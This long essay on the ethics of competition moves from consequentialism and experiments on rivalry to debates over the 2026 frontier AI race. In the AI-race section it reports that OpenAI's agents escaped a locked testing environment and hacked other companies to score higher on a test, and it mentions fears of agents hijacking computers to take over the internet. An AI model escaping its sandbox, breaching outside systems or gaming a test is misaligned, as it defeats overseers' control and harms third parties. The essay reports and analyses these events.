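A strict consequentialist can't disregard anyone's loss, because she has to count it as much as her own. In a blog post, Pruss argued that this makes consequentialism hard to reconcile with ordinary competition. He defined competitors as people who knowingly pursue incompatible goals. If the right act is the one that actually has the best results, both competitors can be right to pursue their goals only when either side's victory would be equally good overall. That must be very rare, since one side usually enjoys victory a little more or has a few more fans. In most matches, then, at least one side would be acting wrongly.

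Judging by expected results doesn't help much. If both players have the same evidence and reason perfectly, they will agree about whose victory would be better, and one of them will be playing for the worse outcome. If they guess at random, each has a one in two chance of thinking the other's victory would be better, so the chance that at least one of them thinks so is three in four. In practice each player may sincerely believe that her own victory matters more, but Pruss thought this belief probably comes from bias. He concluded that consequentialism is wrong.

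After a reader objected, Pruss admitted that he had made "a number of mistakes". A consequentialist judges the act of trying to win, and trying may be right even if the other side's victory would be better. If Ruth tries hard at tennis and loses, Karim enjoys his win more. If she tries hard and wins, that may still be better than the dull match they would have had if she hadn't. Pruss kept the narrower claim that Ruth ought to miss the last shot if she is about to win, Karim's victory would do more good, and she can miss without anyone noticing or enjoying the match much less.

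This narrower claim fits the job better than the tennis, because people rarely enjoy a hard-fought interview. If Karim were about to lose his home and either candidate would serve the hospital equally well, a strict consequentialist in Ruth's place should withdraw or deliberately give a bad answer. Few people think Ruth has to do this. A consequentialist could reply that applicants seldom know who needs a job most, so things go better overall if everyone does her best. That reply resembles Mill's defence of competitive examinations. It allows Ruth to disregard Karim's loss for the sake of the overall results, except in the rare case where she knows that he needs the job more.

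### What contests do to attitudes and conduct

Even if competing doesn't require anyone to want a rival's loss, it may lead many people to want it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead distinguished competition, in which people pursue a goal and the other competitors are secondary, from rivalry, in which the main goal is to beat another person. Deutsch (1948) quotes her distinction in *The Effects of Cooperation and Competition upon Group Process* and reports an early experiment on how people behave in cooperative and competitive groups.

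Deutsch put fifty psychology students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into ten groups of five, which met for three hours a week for six weeks. After watching their first discussions, he matched the groups in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which group in each pair would cooperate. The members of a cooperative group all received the same grade, based on how their group did against four others. In a competitive group, each member's grade depended on how his contribution compared with the other four members'.

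Observers rated members of the cooperative groups as friendlier and more attentive to each other. When the groups discussed problems of human relations, a larger share of remarks were aggressive in the competitive groups. That difference did not appear when they solved puzzles, perhaps because anyone could check the answers. Three judges also rated the cooperative groups' written recommendations about two points higher on a nine-point scale. At the end, the cooperative members said they felt friendlier towards each other than the competitors did, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also did no more together outside class than the competitors.

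Columbia University's *Ten Major Scientific Contributions* reports that Deutsch found competitive tasks lead to "suspicious and hostile attitudes", and that a large body of later research confirmed his basic ideas. His first experiment supports a milder claim. It also didn't compare competition with no competition, because each cooperative group was competing against four others for grades. Friendliness within these groups is therefore no evidence that the groups were friendly to each other.

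Later experimenters disagreed about whether competition makes people behave worse, partly because they used different methods. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to measure how much the method matters. They asked independent research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They ran 45 of the 95 designs, with 18,123 participants in total, or about 400 per design.

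In one experiment, participants received 10p for every puzzle they said they had solved. Those in the competitive version received another 70p if they claimed more than someone else, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, the person in a group of 25 who moved the most sliders to the middle of a screen won £10. Participants then chose how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, people earned symbolic medals for their rank in a group of four, and could then pay a small sum to raise or lower what the other three received.

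Huber and colleagues analysed all 45 designs in the same way and found that competition made behaviour slightly worse, by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.086 means that a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. The results varied a great deal between designs. Four produced clear evidence that competition made people behave worse, one produced clear evidence that it made them behave better, and most of the rest were inconclusive. The half of the designs that the teams had rated more highly showed no clear average effect.

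These results are strong evidence against the claim that competing always brings ill will, and against Kohn's view that competition of any kind or amount is the problem. They are weaker evidence about contests in which people have much to lose. The participants were strangers who met only online and competed for small sums or medals, and they might have treated a colleague differently with their careers at stake.

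Such an experiment also could not settle whether disregard is wrong. Everyone who tried for the £10 in the slider contest was trying to keep it from 24 other people, and probably gave them little thought. The researchers did not count that as bad behaviour, and looked only at what people gave to charity afterwards. The experiment might therefore have found no effect even if every participant had ignored the others' losses. Hussain and his critics could agree on the study's results and still disagree about whether people should treat each other this way when the prize is a livelihood.

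People sometimes try to make others fail even when they gain nothing by it. Beasley, in *Achieve your goals by competing less, not more*, describes a 2019 study by Huang, Lin and Zhang in which participants could win a gift card by making enough words from a set of letters, without having to beat anyone else. The researchers told them that a partner's score was slightly above or below their own, and let them make the partner's task harder or easier. Many sabotaged their partner and worked less on their own words. They intended another's loss because of a comparison, even though they weren't competing for a scarce prize, much as Rousseau would have expected.

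Competitors who know each other well may also behave differently from strangers. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Whatever It Takes to Win*, define "rivalry" narrowly, as a relationship in which a person feels that more is at stake against one particular opponent, whatever the prize. Such rivalry has some good effects. Kilduff says in strategy+business' *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry* that runners ran about five seconds per kilometre faster in races against a rival.

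Rivalry also seems to make people less scrupulous. Kilduff and colleagues looked at 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league and treated teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in the others, a difference of 0.91 standard deviations. Referees may have been stricter in those matches, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, 70 students at Ohio State University could earn 80 cents instead of 40 by lying to a student at another university, who did not exist. Five students suspected this and were excluded. Of the rest, 12 of the 24 who thought they were dealing with a student at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's old rival, lied, compared with 5 of the other 41.

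Once the researchers had taken the rivalry into account, students who disliked the other university more were no more likely to lie to it. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of dislike. But the finding fits a later experiment, in which 243 adults thought of a personal rival, an ordinary competitor or an acquaintance and then imagined negotiating with that person. Kilduff and colleagues report that people who thought of a rival cared more about outperforming the other person, and less about how they did it, than people who thought of an ordinary competitor. This focus on winning largely accounted for their greater dishonesty. They may have stopped caring how they treated their rival without wishing to hurt them.

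In the same experiment, 46.8% of people deceived the rival, 24.7% the ordinary competitor and 19.3% the acquaintance. The gap between the competitor and the acquaintance was small enough to be due to chance, although people said they were somewhat more willing to use dishonest tactics against the competitor.

Earlier research cited by Kilduff and colleagues found that rivalry grows between opponents who are similar, closely matched and often compete with each other. Hussain's two physicists, A and B, fit this description very well because they work in one department and compete for years. Ruth and Karim compete only once, for the accountant's job. If A and B start to hide their results from each other, the department should have expected it, and even someone who finds nothing wrong with disregard can blame the department for that.

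## Whether any objection remains when the outcomes are equal

If the two physicists start hiding their results from each other, anyone who judges rules by their effects can say what is wrong with making them compete. Finding fault is harder if they hide nothing, sleep well and work no longer than they would have anyway. Many of the recent arguments against competition don't cover this second case, because they are about how contests harm the people in them.

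### What contests cost the people in them

Drissen and Engelen use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in. Some of these, such as health, friendship and financial security, matter in almost any life. Others are her own larger aims, such as writing a good novel. Stubbing a toe sets back neither kind of interest, so it doesn't count as a harm.

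They ask what harm a contest does to people beyond leaving the losers without the good. That outcome alone isn't their objection, because when two people want one job, a lottery also leaves one of them without it. They compare contests with lotteries, with giving the good to whoever needs it most, and with using a fixed standard.

Contests do psychological harm because they expose people to judgement. If Karim loses a draw, he has been unlucky, but if he loses after an interview, the panel has decided that he isn't as good as Ruth. Drissen and Engelen think such judgements predictably cause shame and self-doubt, especially in people who lose repeatedly. They cite a finding that students who see their classes as competitive are at greater risk of anxiety and depression. They use such studies to illustrate the harm, not to measure it, and acknowledge other studies that link competition with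 confidence and pride. Giving goods to the neediest avoids judging anyone's performance, though people may find it humiliating to prove how needy they are.

A fixed standard also involves judgement, and someone who fails a driving test may feel as ashamed as someone who loses a contest. But she knows what she has to do to pass next time, and once she can do it, she can stop worrying. If the authorities gave licences only to the better half of each week's candidates, she could drive well and still fail.

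The same example explains the opportunity costs. Under a fixed standard, a learner can stop taking lessons once she is good enough. If only the better half pass, the learners are like Heath's runners, and may all take more lessons without improving anyone's chances. Selection by lottery or by need requires almost no preparation.

Drissen and Engelen illustrate these costs with grants from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They report that 3,727 applicants spent about 550 working years on their proposals in 2012 and that 20.5% succeeded, so about 400 years of work went into failed proposals. The original estimate comes from *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* by Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), who counted 3,727 proposals, not people. Some researchers submitted several. From a survey of 285 researchers, they calculated that a proposal took 34 working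 days on average, or 550 working years for all the proposals (95% confidence interval 513 to 589). Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to be funded.

Competition isn't to blame for all of this. The proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, but only nine of those pages held the key scientific information, so Herbert and colleagues recommended a shorter application. A shorter application may not be enough. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reports a later estimate that applicants spent 614 working years on proposals in 2014, up from 574 in 2012, even though the council had simplified its online form. Applicants may have spent the time they saved trying to outdo each other, or they may just have submitted more proposals.

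Losers benefit from some of the time they spend competing. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) estimated that the application process at four British funding schemes cost 13% of the value of the grants, and that applicants bore 89% of that cost. But they cite earlier research suggesting that applicants refine their ideas and find collaborators while preparing a proposal.

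Drissen and Engelen think the objection grows stronger as the stakes rise and as competition spreads to more of life. A society could have so many contests that people were ranked everywhere they went, even if no single contest mattered much. This is a good reason to look beyond single contests, but it still concerns the harm competition does.

### Whether estrangement is a harm

The third harm that Drissen and Engelen describe is estrangement. People have an interest in keeping their friends and getting on with their colleagues, and contests can damage these relationships. Drissen and Engelen cite a study of American construction workers who had to keep finding new jobs, in which one worker complained of "a lot of back-stabbing".

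They believe this simply adds Hussain's objection to their own. But if estrangement matters because it is a harm, the objection to it is about results. If the construction workers compete for every job and remain on excellent terms, they have not been harmed in this way. Hussain, by contrast, thinks a department mistreats two friends by setting them against each other, even if their friendship survives.

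Drissen and Engelen could reply that being set against a colleague is a harm whatever happens afterwards. They come close to this when they write that colleagues have an interest in not being pitted against each other. But then a contest could never have the same outcome as a lottery, because it would always include one extra harm. One could turn any wrong into a harm this way, for example by saying that people have an interest in not being lied to, even when the lie never affects their lives. This would relabel the disagreement without settling whether the two friends have a complaint when nothing else in their lives has gone worse.

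The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose two physicists have worked for six years towards a fixed standard for tenure and both have met it, but the department unexpectedly loses the money for one of the posts. It can toss a coin or compare their work. If it compares their work, one will learn that her colleagues think less of her work than of the other's, which is a harm that Drissen and Engelen describe. But neither can now do anything to get the post or keep the other from getting it, so by Hussain's definition the comparison doesn't make them rivals. He would presumably treat the comparison like conscription.

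### Wronging people who are no worse off

A person can have a complaint even when nobody is worse off, though someone who cares only about results may deny this. Ripstein's stranger, who naps in an empty house and leaves no trace, wrongs the owner without harming him. Hussain's discriminatory hiring scheme wrongs the people it excludes even if it makes them richer. An official who turns a woman away from a polling station because of her religion wrongs her even if her candidate wins anyway by thousands of votes.

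These examples show that people can be mistreated without being made worse off, but they don't show that competition mistreats anyone. In each, it is easy to say what the victim was owed. The homeowner had a right to the house, and the woman had the same right to vote as everyone else. Critics of competition also need to say what people are owed. Hussain thinks colleagues and citizens owe each other solidarity, but that is much more controversial than the right to vote.

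Much therefore depends on whether the physicists seem mistreated even if the contest doesn't change their prospects or feelings. Many people may feel that they are, but this intuition could have nothing to do with solidarity.

### Whether the intuition can be explained away

One possible source of any remaining objection is the harm that contests usually cause. Most people who have competed for a job remember the worry and the hurt of rejection. When they read that A and B remain good friends, they may still picture them avoiding each other in the corridor, much as someone who knows a snake is harmless may still not want to pick it up.

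Hussain's examples remove some of the usual harms, but no single example clearly removes them all. In one, a department replaces S1, a fixed standard, with S2, a contest. A and B are firm friends, which rules out hostility, but A might still lie awake, or work every weekend because she can't tell when she has done enough. S3 and S4 give the candidates the same chances, one with rivalry and one without, but Hussain doesn't say that the candidates would work or worry equally under both.

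Hussain takes the argument furthest in a footnote about candidates who don't know that they affect each other. If A and B both believe that they only have to meet a standard, they will probably work and worry as if that were true. The complaint about rivalry seems weakest here, and many readers would object mainly that nobody told A and B the truth. Hussain still thinks S2 is defective, because he judges rules by the reasons they would give to people who understood them. Someone who doesn't already accept that method has little reason to agree.

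People may also be reacting to the link between the candidates' fates. Under S2, good news for one is always bad news for the other. Hussain's kidney example keeps this link the same in both cases, because only one patient gets the kidney whether they draw lots or play tennis. But a tennis match would exhaust two very ill people and give the kidney to the better player, so there are other reasons to prefer the lottery. Drissen and Engelen's version of the tenure case also has only one post under both schemes, but under one the physicists can stop striving once they reach the standard.

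S3 and S4 control for linked fates more precisely. Under either scheme, we learn nothing about whether B got tenure from learning that A did. Under S4, though, A's good work still lowers B's chances. A sceptic who says that this is what people dislike has not explained away Hussain's judgement, because Hussain objects to the same thing.

The table shows what each comparison holds constant.

| Comparison | Same pattern of winners and losers | Same feelings between the candidates | Same work and worry |
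|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2, original case | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| S1 and S2, firm friends | No | Yes | Not stated |
| S1 and S2, unaware of the rivalry | No | Probably | Probably |
| S3 and S4 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kidney by lottery or by tennis | Yes | Not stated | No |

A better test would hold all three constant. Suppose the department has one post and two equally good candidates who are close friends. They love physics enough to work the same hours under any scheme, they don't worry, and neither would mind losing a contest more than losing a lottery. The department can announce either a contest or a coin toss. Either way, each candidate has a 50% chance and the department gets an equally good physicist. The difference is that in a contest each could raise her own chance by lowering the other's.

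The usual harms and the linked fates can't easily explain an objection to this contest. Many academics would prefer it to the coin, and Drissen and Engelen accept that a lottery may leave people without a sense of accomplishment or control. Hussain could say that these benefits outweigh a real fault in the contest, and his opponents could say it has no fault. So asking which scheme people prefer won't settle the question. It would be better to ask whether the loser has any complaint about being made to compete, even if she preferred the contest.

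### Running one contest to prevent five

If she does have a complaint, it still matters whether rivalry is only a bad state of affairs, which everyone has reason to reduce, or whether there is a constraint against setting people against each other. When running one contest would prevent several others, the first view gives us a reason to run it, while the constraint may forbid it.

Suppose a funding body wants to try out S2, and five universities have each agreed to impose it on two young physicists. The funder will cancel all five trials if the head of another department runs one instead, but she would have to impose S2 on A and B, who would otherwise keep S1. The six contests would be alike, no candidate would be in more than one, and none would cause stress, wasted work or bad feeling.

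If rivalry is only a bad state, she should run the contest, because there will then be one rivalry instead of five. If there is a constraint against setting people against each other, she should refuse. A and B could complain that she had done this to them, and she could not answer them by saying that she had spared ten other people.

Whether she should run the contest depends on the details of the case. If she controlled all six departments, she would only be choosing between running one contest and running five, and people on both sides might tell her to run one. If A and B would otherwise have had to enter all five contests, they would probably agree to enter one instead. Unless the constraint is absolute, the number of contests prevented also matters. Someone who wouldn't run one contest to prevent five might run one to prevent five thousand.

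Rousseau, Hussain and the religious writers don't discuss this case, so their answers have to be inferred from their views. The religious objections have different implications. The objection in Dhammapada 201 is to the hatred and pain that victory brings, so it is a reason to prevent contests that cause them, but not these harmless ones. Aquinas objects to envy, and presumably wouldn't have let Karim envy Ruth in order to keep five other people from envy. Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come (Romans 3:8). But the head of department doesn't envy anyone by running a contest. She exposes two people to the temptation to envy instead of ten, so Aquinas's objection doesn't rule out the contest unless exposing them is itself a sin.

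Maurice's objection could be read as a constraint or as a goal. If running a contest means telling two members of one family that they are opponents, then running one to prevent five others is like telling one lie to prevent five, which Augustine would have forbidden. If Maurice mainly wanted more fellowship in the world, she should run the contest. Rav Huna's ruling supports a constraint most clearly. It gives the established miller a claim against his neighbour, which the neighbour couldn't answer by saying that his new mill would keep newcomers out of five other alleyways.

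Rousseau's objection probably supports running the contest. He worried mostly about what comparison does to people, so he had reason to want fewer occasions for it, and the tutor in *Emile* stages races for a good purpose. His complaint about the rich is about what they want, whatever the results, but the head of department could run the contest without wanting anyone to be worse off.

Hussain's view is harder to apply. He calls his approach nonconsequentialist, and asks whether a set of rules respects the relationship between the people who live under it. On that approach, S2 is defective in A and B's department however many contests it prevents elsewhere, which suggests a constraint. He also says there is an "absolute constraint" on making people rivals for their survival, so the emperor presumably may not open one arena to close five. But a defective tenure scheme might still be justified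 overall, since Hussain thinks freedom justifies some rivalry. He doesn't say whether preventing the same defect elsewhere could justify it too.

Most people would probably run one tenure contest to prevent five without much hesitation. They would hesitate far more over the arena, but someone may die there. If the loser only had to wait in a locked room for an hour, most of that hesitation would probably disappear. This suggests that if there is a constraint against setting people against each other, it is weak when little is at stake.

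### What might change people's minds

People who think only results matter should reconsider if careful readers still think the loser has a complaint when everything in the table is equal. They would have more reason to if those readers could say what she was owed without mentioning anything bad that happened to her. An independent argument that colleagues or citizens owe each other solidarity would help Hussain's side more than another example about physicists.

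Hussain's side should worry if the intuition fades as the harms are removed. Researchers could test this by describing a tenure decision to several groups of people and asking how badly the department treated the candidates. They would vary separately whether the rules made the candidates rivals and whether anyone lost sleep, time or friends. If the answers depended on the losses but not on the rivalry, the intuition would look like a response to harm. That wouldn't prove Hussain wrong, since people can be mistaken about what they owe each other, but he wants his theory to fit their considered judgements.

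He might also have to reconsider if people could compete without having serious reasons to disregard each other. Althorpe (2025), in *Community through market competition*, argues that market exchange and community can be reconciled, partly through people's motives for competing. Suppose a baker competes because she wants her neighbours to have good bread. If the baker across the street makes better bread, she loses customers but still gets part of what she wanted, so she has some reason to be pleased. But she still needs customers to pay her rent.

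## What critics and defenders say about the race to build frontier AI

Leaders of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, describe themselves rather like the baker who competes to give her neighbours good bread. They say they want to cure diseases, but they also compete for customers, investors and staff. In the second half of 2026, several of them said this competition was moving too fast.

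Racing, in the strict sense, means developing frontier AI faster than one otherwise would to be ahead of rivals. Most critics object to what racing may cause, but a few object to the spirit in which people race, which comes closer to saying that racing is wrong in itself.

### Who is racing, and for what

The leading American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI lab is DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind.

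The companies want customers and capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest listing in history. Governments want economic and military strength. Companies can share much of this, but a lead gained by fully automating AI development would be harder to share. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they could do all of it, the first company or country to reach that point might pull further and further ahead, though nobody knows whether that would happen.

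In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

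On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next frontier model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, but smaller research projects continue. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The US government has not limited how fast companies can develop AI. In September President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord that, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits. By early December Congress had three serious bills before it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and the first to deal directly with the pace of development. The act would let federal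 officials limit how fast a company's models improve, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the rate AI has been advancing.

### Religious objections

At the launch of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that it expressed the conviction that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed", according to Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026). He admitted that the phrase was forceful and said he had chosen it to awaken consciences. He compared this call with the Church's long support for nuclear disarmament, and said that moral discernment and public accountability must accompany every great technological power.

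Much of the case for nuclear disarmament rests on the harm the bombs would do if someone used them. Leo's comparison suggests a similar fear about AI. But he also explains disarming AI as freeing it from certain "logics", which seems to mean ways of thinking about what AI is for. That is an objection to the spirit in which people build AI, and it could apply to a company or government that wanted to use AI to dominate its rivals, even if it never succeeded and nobody was harmed.

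The Church has made this kind of objection to nuclear weapons too. Leo's predecessor, Francis, said in Hiroshima in 2019 that possessing them was immoral, as was using them in war. But possession may be wrong only because it makes use more likely, so the comparison doesn't prove that Leo objects to the race apart from its dangers. It also doesn't follow that he objects to all competition between AI companies. Pius XI accepted free competition within limits in *Quadragesimo Anno*, and two companies can sell rival products without trying to dominate anyone.

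Other religious statements have been mainly about results. In January 2025 two Vatican departments warned in *Antiqua et Nova* that autonomous weapons could start a destabilising arms race, and worried about a few companies' power over AI. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump to support quickly developing AI that helps cure diseases, but oppose building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. They objected to what the race might produce, and would apparently have been content for America to race towards cures.

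### The employees' letter

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) counts 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

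The signatories say that AI could greatly improve the future, but that this isn't guaranteed. They point out that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Their argument is about effects. They don't criticise anyone for wanting to be first, and their argument would be much weaker if automated research turned out to be slow and easy to control.

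Employees of AI companies, and then the companies themselves, have asked a government to help them slow their own work. Axios describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all slowed down, but each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. The two considerate physicists competing for tenure faced the same problem. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards.

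### Amodei's two races

Amodei (2026) took the letter's name for his own proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he says companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason is that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up AI development, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within six to twelve months, agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

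He proposes three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law now makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

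Amodei objects to what he calls a race to the bottom, in which commercial incentives make the dangers of AI worse. This too is an objection to the effects of competition. He also calls building AI too fast "reckless". That criticism applies to the builder even if luck prevents a disaster, but the conduct is reckless because of the risk it creates.

Amodei does not object to competition as such, and wants companies to compete over safety in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks this works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

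Amodei's race to the top uses ordinary competition for scarce staff to spread safety practices. A recruit can work for only one company, but all the companies can adopt the same safety practice without taking anything from one another. He admits that there is a "real tension" because a company that is ahead has more influence on the others but also makes the whole field move faster. His evidence that the benefit is greater comes from his own experience of running one of the competitors, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about it.

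In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse and describes the present arrangement as an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". But he observes that Anthropic is winning this race, and doesn't think that the people who profit from it should decide how fast it goes. His objection to who has the authority to decide, unlike his objection to the race's effects, would remain even if Amodei chose exactly the right speed.

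Some critics want to stop much more than Amodei does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by AP, compares the attempt to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) to "playing Russian roulette". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on it. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and has modelled its campaign on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. These critics also object to the danger. In a September poll that AP helped to conduct, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", though people can think that without having a view on competition.

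### Keeping ahead of a worse rival

Amodei both criticizes and defends the race. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In May Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. It added that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, and mainly had to avoid wasting that lead.

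He fears swarms of armed drones that decide whom to kill and a worldwide dictatorship that can watch everything anyone does, among other dangers. A critic collects some of these fears in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. On this argument, a democracy may have to race even if it would prefer that nobody did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown designed so that China can't overtake the United States. He would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and protect American models from theft.

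*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

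Others opposed a slowdown for different reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. Meta's delay shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone, but not that every company will. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's later plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that established companies would be using regulation to protect themselves.

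Trump thought Amodei's plan would help China, but the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* also rejected Amodei's first essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's complaint that Amodei wanted to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly.

The argument about a worse rival assumes that slowing down would give up the lead, but ChinaTalk's analysis casts doubt on this. Chinese companies save time by following American ones, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's output. Without American models to follow, they would be perhaps 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. If following saves them about six months, and American companies keep each new model private for another six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap may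 hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. These rough estimates make it harder to assume that China gains a month for every month of American delay.

According to *The New Indian Express*, a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, models the problem with two competitors, each of which can race or pause. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how likely it is that there is a prize at all. In one case, called Trust, both would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the one behind races to catch up.

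An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the prize matters. Suppose a country gets a benefit worth 5 if both competitors pause. If it races while the other pauses, it gets the winner's prize but accepts a 10% chance of a disaster. When the prize is worth 8, racing is the better choice unless the disaster would do at least 30 in harm (8 minus 10% of 30 is 5). When the prize is worth 20, racing is better unless the harm would be at least 150. So anyone who believes the winner of the AI race wins everything will find it much harder to agree to a pause.

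The newspaper's columnist thinks that Amodei assumes a case of Subversion and tries to address it by restricting China's supply of chips. In the model, however, the trailing competitor stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it has fewer chips. On that reasoning, the United States should put more effort into sharing evidence of the dangers with China. Verification would still be a problem. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

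### Benefits and the balance of power

Another defence is that racing brings the benefits of AI sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people will die because of any delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also mention benefits to scientific discovery, new businesses and defence against cyberattacks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes them as saying it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both now want limits on how fast or how far AI develops, so neither company thinks the benefits justify unlimited speed.

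OpenAI also defended competition on 30 November, arguing that it encourages innovation, gives users more choice and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated in one organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The Greeks, as Nietzsche describes them, similarly wanted a second genius so that no single one would dominate.

OpenAI distinguishes this from a race "in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". The distinction matters because competitors can no longer check a company that has won outright. This defence therefore supports having several companies, but it gives none of them a reason to hurry unless one is about to get so far ahead that the rest can't catch up. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope that one country will win.

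People who fear concentrated power may also distrust the proposed remedies. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He added that only large companies can afford the lawyers that strict rules require, so the rules could keep smaller competitors out.

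### Whether "race" is the right word

The dispute over the word "race" began more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that such talk could encourage people to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing yet. A country that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to start. Because of its age, the paper is better evidence of how the language developed than of how companies behave now.

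Later writers questioned whether the description was accurate. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that countries were spending far too little on military AI to be in an arms race, though he worried that fear of falling behind would lead them to use unsafe systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he doubted the common claim that the United States and China were racing to superintelligence.

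The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American version of the idea to about 2021 and 2022, when concern about AI misuse in general turned into concern about China. American policy then came to have two aims, helping American companies reach human-level AI first and slowing China down. In October 2022, the government imposed sweeping export controls.

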